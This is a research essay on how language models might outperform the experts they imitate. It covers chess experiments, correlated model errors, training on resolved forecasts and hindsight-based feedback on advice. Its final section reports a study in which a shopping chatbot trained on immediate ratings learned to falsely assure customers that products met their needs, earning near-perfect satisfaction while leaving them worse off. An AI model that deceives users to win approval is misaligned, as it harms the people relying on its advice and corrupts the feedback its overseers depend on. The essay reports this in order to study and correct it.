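A language model can copy experts much more flexibly than a regression can. It can represent cues that matter only in combination, and it learns from millions of writers at once. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, used a formal model to explain how such a copy might surpass the people it learned from. It can average away the noise in their answers. People also tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like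 an entomologist. He warned that it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. His post was mostly theoretical, and he found little evidence at the time of models surpassing the best humans by imitation.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They capped player ratings in the training data at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points.) Each record ended with the game's result, but the training didn't favour winning moves.

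The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, but only when their temperature was near zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks moves to which it assigns a lower probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it learned from its training data. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the low temperature was necessary, at least in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to supply any given example. Suppose there are $k$ experts and expert $i$ earns an average reward of $R_i$. A model that matches the mixture of their behaviour is in effect choosing one of them at random for each answer, so its average reward is

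$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i.$$

A model that plays each move as often as the experts did performs at their average, so it can't beat the best of them. Picking the likeliest move instead works like taking a vote. If weak players mostly find the right move but blunder in different ways, the right move gets the most votes. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model favor likelier moves, raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions, and in some it was more than five points.

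The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data were less varied. They suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates 1500-rated players from 2000-rated ones. Stronger players may share blind spots, which a vote among them cannot remove. The paper also states explicitly that the effect consists of removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond its experts.

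Chess players also find out within the hour whether they won. A model that copies them therefore learns from people who had seen the consequences of many thousands of moves, even though the model was never rewarded for winning. The director who signed the market-entry memo has had no such practice at making decisions and seeing how they turn out.

### Three ways to surpass the sources

Voting can remove errors only when several people have tackled the same question. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this process denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, selection and generalization. They tested each on language models, using paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about an invented world of people and places.

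In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made up plausible answers for the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. The experts were usually wrong, but their wrong answers differed, so the correct answer was still the most common one.

Selection relies on specialists writing mostly about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, and a test draws equally on both fields. Each of them scores 70%. If each also writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that simply reproduces the mixture scores

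$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

No vote is necessary. If both write equally about everything, the model scores 70%, and if each writes mainly about the other's field it scores 54%. Abreu and colleagues proved the general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is the quality of an expert's answer to a question and $g$ is the expert's share of the text about it. In other words, the person who knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In their experiments, models trained on enough specialists came close to perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts. Law and cryptography probably meet the condition. Political forecasting may not, since Tetlock found that the media tended to favour less accurate experts.

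A model generalizes when it answers a question that none of its sources could answer. For example, one writer might know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model trained on separate facts like these answered 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a crude shortcut based only on which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. A model could help with the market-entry memo in a similar way if one document describes a competitor's plans, another gives the cost of warehouses, and nobody at the company has read both.

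Cunningham also suggests that a model might find patterns its sources missed. Suppose its training text includes many records of where astronomers saw Venus, but no astronomer has worked out the planet's cycle. The model might answer as those astronomers would if asked where Venus will be in June, but give the correct position if asked to continue an observer's log for that month. It would then outperform the experts, but it needs text full of observations to do so, so this is better described as learning from outcomes than as copying judgment.

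In all three experiments by Abreu and colleagues, every correct fact came from an expert who had it right. The models could collect, filter and combine that knowledge, but the framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Random and shared error

Whether a vote among experts helps depends on how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose a large group of experts answers a set of yes-or-no questions. On four fifths of the questions, 60% of the experts are right. On the remaining fifth, only 40% are right, because the majority shares a misconception. A model that has learned these proportions can answer in two ways.

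| Way of answering | First four fifths | Last fifth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample an answer in proportion to the experts | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Always give the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The second way is far better overall, and it beats any expert whose accuracy is near the group's average, because it removes random errors. But it entrenches the errors that experts share, so it is certain to fail on the last fifth of the questions. Someone who asked several experts one of those questions would probably get the right answer from one of them, but would never get it from the model, however often they asked.

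The model's confidence doesn't reveal where it fails. If it reports the experts' proportions as probabilities, it gives its answer a 60% chance on every question but is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.20. An analyst who checked a sample of the answers could have it report 80% instead, which would improve the score to 0.16. That small amount of outcome data would make the model well calibrated across the whole set, but it would still report 80% on the questions it always gets wrong, because the experts split 60 to 40 on those too.

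The number of experts who are wrong matters less than whether they agree on the same wrong answer. If a question has seven possible answers and the 60% of experts who are wrong split evenly among the six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 10% and the right answer is the most common, with 40%.

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experienced corn judges rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The judges largely agreed, and a regression copied a typical judge closely, but its predictions had little relation to the harvest. The judges had put too much weight on the length of the ear. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Suspiciousness had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults.

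A consistent copy of biased judges can do more harm than the judges themselves. Armstrong gives the example of peer review, where experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising results. He concludes that scientists with new findings should hope that reviewers are unreliable, because an inconsistent reviewer will occasionally approve one.

For numerical forecasts, a formula shows how quickly shared error limits the benefit of averaging. If $n$ forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of them has an error correlation of $\rho$, then the expected squared error of their average is

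$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters cuts the squared error by 53%, and averaging a very large number cuts it by 80%. With a correlation of 0.77, the cuts are 15% and 23%.

The second correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The contrast probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even flawless forecasters would have correlated errors. The size of this effect in the human figures depends on the tasks used to measure them.

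Tests with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large set of test results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baseline rates. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not solve the problem. Some of that agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would tend to contradict those together. One likely reason for the overlap is that models from different companies learn from much of the same text, though they also share training methods and designs.

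In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but identifying which one required an answer key.

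## The view that outcomes can be added later: training on resolved forecasts

The answers to questions about public events eventually appear in the news. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pretraining text contains nothing, so a model with a cutoff in June 2024 has never read who won that November's US presidential election. The people training it in 2026 already know the result, so they can give the model articles from October 2024, ask for a forecast and score it within seconds.

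Supporters of this approach can accept Sutton's complaint that imitating text gives a model no feedback on whether it was right. They reply that a model can forecast events from articles published before a given date, and later articles can then be used to grade its forecasts.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) made limited use of outcomes in training. The researchers had a model write several lines of reasoning about each question, kept those whose forecasts beat a prediction market (a site where people bet on events, so that prices can serve as probabilities), and trained the model to reproduce them. The model still learned by imitation, but outcomes determined which reasoning it imitated. Since then, researchers have increasingly used the outcome itself as the reward.

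### One question, four forecasts

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues cut off an archive of English-language news at some date and had a model write a yes-or-no question that later news should settle. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built questions the same way in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce the end or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. Its cutoff was 15 January, so the model being trained, called the predictor, had access only to articles from that day or earlier.

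A separate model, the resolver, reads the later news and records whether the event happened. It stays fixed throughout training and is never given the predictor's forecast or reasoning, so it can't reward an argument for sounding good, as a human rater or an AI judge might. The resolver can misread the news, but its mistakes don't depend on how well a forecast is argued. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.

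The predictor reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It answers each question four times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the four forecasts usually differ. The reward for each is its log score. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R_j.$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes the text that led to a forecast more likely if the forecast's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All four forecasts start from the same articles, so subtracting the average keeps a hard question from counting against all of them.

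Suppose the four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Advantage | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.59 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| 70% | −0.36 | +0.33 | −1.20 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 | +0.41 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.92 | −0.22 | +0.88 |

If the event happens, the update strengthens the reasoning behind the 90% forecast most, so a single question can reward a bold forecast that was right by luck. But if the event doesn't happen, that forecast loses twice what it would have gained. If events like this one happen 70% of the time, the advantages average +0.05 for the 90% forecast, +0.20 for the 70% forecast, +0.12 for the 50% forecast and −0.38 for the 20% forecast, so the honest forecast of 70% gains most over many such questions.

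### Better probabilities from a weak start

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 293 later questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across ten bands of forecasts, between the stated probability and how often the events happened.

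| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | −0.721 | 0.218 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | −0.700 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | −0.683 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | −0.574 | 0.104 |

Training halved the calibration error, and the trained model beat a related model seven times its size. But the untrained model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have received for always saying 50%, and its log score was worse than the −0.693 it would have received for doing so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting faults such as overconfidence, which requires no insight into politics or business.

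Turtel and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, because their company, Lightning Rod, offers a proprietary toolkit for generating such training data. The company reports using it to produce about 5,000 examples on supply-chain disruption in a few hours. The researchers did publish their model and dataset, so others can check the work.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, also improved a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, by training it on about 10,000 resolved questions. When Mantic supplied research on each question and tools for building a probability distribution, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. When Mantic supplied neither, the gain was only 3 points.

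In the previous tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved "yes". A forecaster who knew only that rate and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored 22.3, almost half the trained model's score.

In the study of scoring rules, training improved the model's calibration much more than its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Of the training questions, 27% resolved "yes", and giving every test question a 27% chance would have earned a Brier score of about 0.204. Untrained gpt-oss-120b scored 0.186. Training with the Brier score as the reward improved this to 0.165 and cut the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 72% of the time, and the trained model about 75%.

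Turtel and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, compared five proper scoring rules as rewards and got somewhat different forecasters. The log score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, while the Brier score gave the best ranking of events. Each result came from one training run, and small differences between the log and Brier versions changed when the researchers repeated the training. Mantic preferred the Brier score because it made training more stable, possibly by limiting the penalty for one confident mistake to 1 point.

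### Questions with open answers

A model that reasons badly still has a good chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, because such a model is unlikely to guess Yulia Svyrydenko. After filtering, they had 52,183 questions from news articles. They used these and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to train OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters.

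The reward needed some care. Paying the model only for right answers ruined its stated confidence, as described earlier. Paying it only by the Brier score caused a different problem. In their version, a model that states an answer with confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If $q$ really is its chance of being right, it can expect

$$q\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-q)q^2 = q^2.$$

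A guess given with an honest 10% confidence then earns only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Because guessing added so little reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues added a full point for each right answer. This raises the value of the 10% hunch to 0.11, and because the extra point doesn't depend on $q$, the model still does best by stating its actual confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and the Brier score did not get worse.

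On 302 later questions from news outlets absent from the training data, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, although some larger models named the right answer more often. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on the academic exams GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of which concern the future. The model seems to have learned something general about when it is likely to be right, which is the most encouraging sign that practice on news events could improve judgment elsewhere. But exam questions have settled answers, so answering them is still quite different from deciding whether to enter a market.

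### Live events and models that search

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events whose outcomes nobody knew yet. At 8:00 each evening, their system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The models had to search the web at least once before each forecast. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looked up the results, scored the stored forecasts and updated the models. After eight days, all three were forecasting better and were better calibrated.

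Asking about the real future prevents the answer from leaking into the evidence, but it has drawbacks. The system couldn't find results in time for about 36% of questions and discarded them. If slow or postponed events differ from the rest, the models learn from a skewed sample. Few decisions that call for judgment turn out well or badly by the next evening. The models could also look up betting odds, so they may have partly learned to copy those odds.

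FutureWorld also rewards the model's searches, along with everything else it did to reach its forecast. Two studies from October 2026 train search in the same way but on past events. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, asking it for forecasts at several dates before each outcome. The model could search, read articles and run code inside Forecast-Dojo, an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the archive and report that all 12 models they tested there forecast worse than the market.

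AlphaBet's training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores look high because they add up the squared errors over every possible answer. Spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, which scored 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

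To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues took the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better, and when neither had any articles, it still scored 0.035 better. Training therefore improved search a little and the use of evidence somewhat more, but more than half of the 0.06 gain remained without any articles, which a better sense of base rates would explain.

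The same study casts some doubt on training with articles picked for the model. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo worsened to 0.765, though it improved on another benchmark. The model also searched and read less than it did before the training.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. They emphasize that its Brier score of 0.254 beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), but both are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those to which the market gave a chance of between 10% and 90%, but the market's prices still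 scored 0.189.

### How the answer gets in

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. It makes the model look better than it is in a test, and it can do lasting harm in training because the model learns to find the answer in the material rather than to weigh evidence. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, report that some early claims of near-expert forecasting were discredited because of leakage. Some researchers had tested models on events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and others had let search results include documents from after the forecast date.

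Questions generated from an article can contain their own answers, because the model writing them already knows what happened. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, even though their instructions forbade it. They had a second model rewrite the offending passages and deleted questions that still contained the answer. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the forecasting model worse. Training on the same number with the leaks removed improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. *Curating the Future*, a later version of their paper, also reports that training on the raw questions lowers performance.

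Dates on articles aren't fully reliable either. Publishers update old pages, and search engines may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model no articles from the month before a question's resolution date. Newspapers also report some events late, so an article published before the recorded resolution date may already contain the answer.

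A subtler leak comes from choosing only questions that have resolved. Suppose someone builds a dataset in June and includes the question "Will the minister resign before December?" The question can have resolved by June only if the minister has already resigned, so every question of this kind in the dataset has the answer "yes". *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this in its test by using only questions originally due to close before the data was assembled. It also trained the model on each question only once, because by a second pass the model could have memorized the outcome.

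A model's knowledge cutoff is sometimes uncertain. Turtel and colleagues write in *Future-as-Label* that all their training events resolved after Qwen3-32B's cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers never published a cutoff, and that the models give inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its pretraining text could in principle cover some of the training events and even some of the test events. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it didn't remember many answers. It is safer to use only events from after a model's release, as Ye and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues did.

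### One outcome is weak evidence

Even without leakage, outcomes are noisy labels. If every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives them all 90% gets a better Brier score on seven events in ten than one who gives them all 70%. The 70% forecaster does better on average, but it takes about 84 independent events before that lead is twice its standard error. A model can easily get that much practice from the news.

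Scoring forecasts by their outcomes can also reward bad reasoning. Afifi and colleagues give an example in which their trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Their leak filter blocked two of the pages the model tried to open. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, found an article from August 2024, and considered what he might do if he won that election. It answered 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. In training, a score like that would reinforce the whole line of reasoning, at least if the model's other attempts at the question scored worse.

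Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that this happens often. They examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live Polymarket questions, looking for errors such as overstated evidence or unjustified changes in probability. Attempts with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. With only 30 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from sound reasoning. Some of these errors may also be less serious than they look.

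They solved this by leaving outcomes out of the reward. Another model graded each stage of the research on how well it searched, checked sources and justified its probabilities, and gave −1 to any stage that contained invented facts or similar failures. On 126 Polymarket questions, this training improved the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147 with one RL method but only to 0.160 with GRPO. On a second benchmark, the score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 and 0.176, respectively. A model can therefore become a better forecaster without being trained on outcomes, although the researchers still needed outcomes to measure the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reduces the noise in another way, by using a market's price as the label.

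### Drift toward 0% and 100%

In 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained with standard GRPO placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of exactly zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, after describing this as only extremely unlikely. A small change to GRPO cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish. Penalties for such text reduced the problem.

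The change concerned a step that Turtel and colleagues also left out of *Future-as-Label*. After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This can help keep updates to a similar size in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but in forecasting the spread depends on what happened.

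Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the log scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. If it doesn't, they range from −0.92 to −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake relative to the reward for a confident success.

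| Forecast | Average advantage, mean subtracted | Average advantage, also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Without the division, training favours the true 70%. With it, training favours 90% and discourages the truth. For questions with any number of possible answers, Ye and colleagues derived the probability that the division makes the model aim for. With two answers and very large groups it is approximately

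$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0},$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the spreads of the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. Putting in the numbers from the example gives 89%. As the forecasts rise toward that figure, the two spreads grow further apart and the target rises again.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already shown that this process pushes forecasts on yes-or-no questions to the extremes. They simulated 20 kinds of event with different true probabilities and let the model choose any forecast from 1% to 99%. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to 1% if the true probability was below 50% and to 99% if it was above. They then used results from real experiments to train a language model to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error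 was 0.29 with standard GRPO and about 0.04 without the division.

In both experiments, the models picked the likelier answer about equally often with and without the division, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found much the same with GLM-4.5-Air, under both the Brier and the log score. This drift is a flaw in one training recipe, and developers can fix it by leaving out the division. But it shows that outcomes and a proper scoring rule don't guarantee calibrated forecasts if the algorithm distorts the reward.

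### Events and decisions

Training on resolved forecasts could add some of what the market-entry memo lacks. If a model practised on questions such as "Will this retailer's new branch still be open in eighteen months?", it could learn how often such ventures survive and which early signs matter. Most of the training so far has had shorter horizons, from one day in FutureWorld to at most 90 days in the study of scoring rules. Such training also relies on reported events, so it would miss many private ventures.

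A larger archive wouldn't remove the problem of hidden information that Ortega and colleagues described. Suppose directors enter only markets that they have private reasons to like, and 40% of these ventures succeed. In the markets they turn down, only 10% would have succeeded. News coverage contains results only for the markets they enter. A model trained on those results can be perfectly calibrated when it gives new ventures a 40% chance of success. But if the two kinds of market look alike on paper, it will also give a 40% chance to a venture in a market that a well-informed director would have refused. Its forecasts are reliable as long as directors keep choosing as before, but become too optimistic once a company relies on the model to choose.

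The model also gets no feedback on its own decisions, except when it searches. AlphaBet's choice of what to read affects its forecast and therefore its reward, which is a small case of learning from the consequences of its decisions.

Even this works only over short periods. Ye and colleagues let one version of the model keep a notebook, so that its notes from one date could help it forecast the same event later. The model scored slightly worse with the notebook than without it. They suggest this is because the model is rewarded for each forecast separately, so it gets no credit for writing a note that improves a later one.

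## Training on the later results of advice

Unlike the accuracy of a forecast, the success of advice depends on the person who receives it. If a chatbot advises a café owner to open a second branch, the result depends on whether she follows the advice, how well she runs the branch, and the local economy. Newspapers are unlikely to report the result, so the developer finds out only if she shares it.

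### Why late results teach slowly

Suppose the chatbot gave the owner ten replies before she decided, and the branch made a profit a year later. That one result has to serve as feedback on all ten replies, though some may have been bad. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

A simplified case shows what this costs. Each good reply adds one point to the final result, each bad one subtracts a point, and half of all replies are good. A developer who could score the third reply by itself would need only one good and one bad example to see the two-point difference. With only final results, the developer has to compare $n$ conversations in which that reply was good with $n$ in which it was bad, while the other nine replies vary at random. The standard error of the comparison is

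$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9}{n}},$$

so the difference is twice its standard error only when $n$ reaches 18. With a hundred replies per conversation, $n$ has to reach 198.

Causes outside the conversation add more noise. If one version of the advice raises first-year profit by $d$ over another, and profits vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the same test needs $8\sigma^2/d^2$ cases of each version. The table assumes the better advice is worth €10,000 to an owner who follows it.

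| Variation in profit from other causes | Cases per version if every owner follows the advice | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 32 | about 130 |
| €50,000 | 200 | about 800 |
| €100,000 | 800 | about 3,200 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of cases, and so does halving the share of owners who follow the advice.

Collecting more cases doesn't help if the people who report back are unrepresentative. Suppose half of 1,000 owners succeed, and 10% of those who succeed tell the developer, compared with 30% of those who fail. The developer hears of 50 successes and 150 failures, which gives a success rate of 25% instead of 50%. With the same reporting rates, a million owners would give the same wrong figure. An assistant that chooses when to offer help also gets incomplete feedback. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that the assistant sees people reject a poor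 suggestion, but can't tell whether they needed help when it stayed silent. Rewarding it for accepted suggestions favours offering help at moments when people accept easily.

Measuring results too early can also bias them. *DMRL* (2026) notes that in advertising, a customer who hasn't bought yet can be mistaken for one who never will. A café can fail within months but may need years to repay its costs, so early results would understate how often cafés succeed. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) compared ways of handling late feedback in simulations and in a task of choosing prompts for language models. Giving extra weight to the results that had arrived, based on how likely they were to arrive by then, worked better than ignoring the missing results or filling them in with a model's biased predictions.

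Some researchers try to solve the credit problem by having another model judge each turn. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) does this by repeatedly estimating how a dialogue will end, much like the temporal-difference learning that Sutton recommends for startups. But *UserRL* (2025) found that scoring whole dialogues worked better than rewarding turns differently. Estimates for individual turns are guesses, so they can replace one kind of noise with another.

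In *AdviSD* (2026), a reviewer reads the complete record of a task, including which checks failed, and writes a correction for each piece of advice. The model then learns from a version of itself that has seen the correction. The instructions forbid adding later facts to earlier advice, which guards against errors such as faulting a plant operator for spending two minutes on a test whose result is obvious in hindsight.

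### Earlier uses of hindsight

Hindsight experience replay, a method OpenAI researchers published in 2017, helped robots learn from failed attempts. If a simulated arm tries to push a puck to one spot and the puck stops at another, the method stores the attempt a second time as a successful example of pushing the puck to the second spot.

Relabelling a goal in this way differs from grading an answer by its result. If the venture in the market-entry memo failed, relabelling could change the goal to losing €2 million in eighteen months and treat the memo as a correct way to reach it. The model would then learn something true about the results of such a plan. Grading keeps the company's original goal and marks the memo down for missing it.

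Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) applied the term "hindsight" to language models in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They trained a model on sequences that labeled worse answers with words such as "Bad" and better ones "Good", and then asked it for a good answer. When people compared summaries, they preferred this model's 45% of the time and those of a model trained with RLHF 31% of the time, and called the rest ties. The labels came from people's ratings of the text, so they contained no information about what happened to anyone who relied on it.

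### Simulating what happens to the customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had evaluators judge advice after seeing its consequences, which a language model simulated. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their argument starts from what a person knows when rating a chatbot at the end of a conversation. They call the benefit this person expects the foresight value:

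$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $U$ is the benefit the person can expect, given both. The person's beliefs about the world, $b$, depend on $z$, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic. The hindsight value takes the state of the world from a model instead:

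$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s, z)\big].$$

This world model, $P$, doesn't take the conversation as input, so nothing the chatbot says can change what it predicts about the television. The conversation still affects what the person buys, and training rewards or penalizes the chatbot for that.

For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells the customer that a set has 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives the set a 20% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Training on the foresight value therefore rewards the false assurance, while training on the hindsight value punishes it.

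Raters who are asked to think further ahead are still predicting the results of advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), for example, had people rank advice separately by what they predicted the recipient would want now and by what they predicted would help in the longer term.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with a chatbot that helped people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. Each conversation was about three options with different prices and eight features, such as screen resolution or a gluten-free menu. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw the full table of features, and the customer had to ask the chatbot about them.

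Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate a customer who talked to two chatbots, made a decision after each conversation, and then said which service it preferred. The customer gave this preference either right after deciding (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the option it had chosen met its requirement (hindsight). For each setting, they collected 11,000 comparisons, using 10,000 to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and keeping 1,000 for validation. They used another 1,200 examples for testing.

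They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something that didn't meet their requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

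The results below are for Llama-2-7B acting as a shopping adviser. In PPO, the chatbot writes new answers during training, and a second model, trained on the comparisons, scores them. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the stored comparisons.

| Feedback used in training | Method | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by the 70B model | PPO | 0.41 | +0.18 |
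| Hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | PPO | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight simulated by the 70B model | DPO | 0.35 | +0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing, because everyone else scored 0 or more. With simulated hindsight, both measures rose, although satisfaction ended well below the misleading chatbot's near-perfect ratings.

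The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

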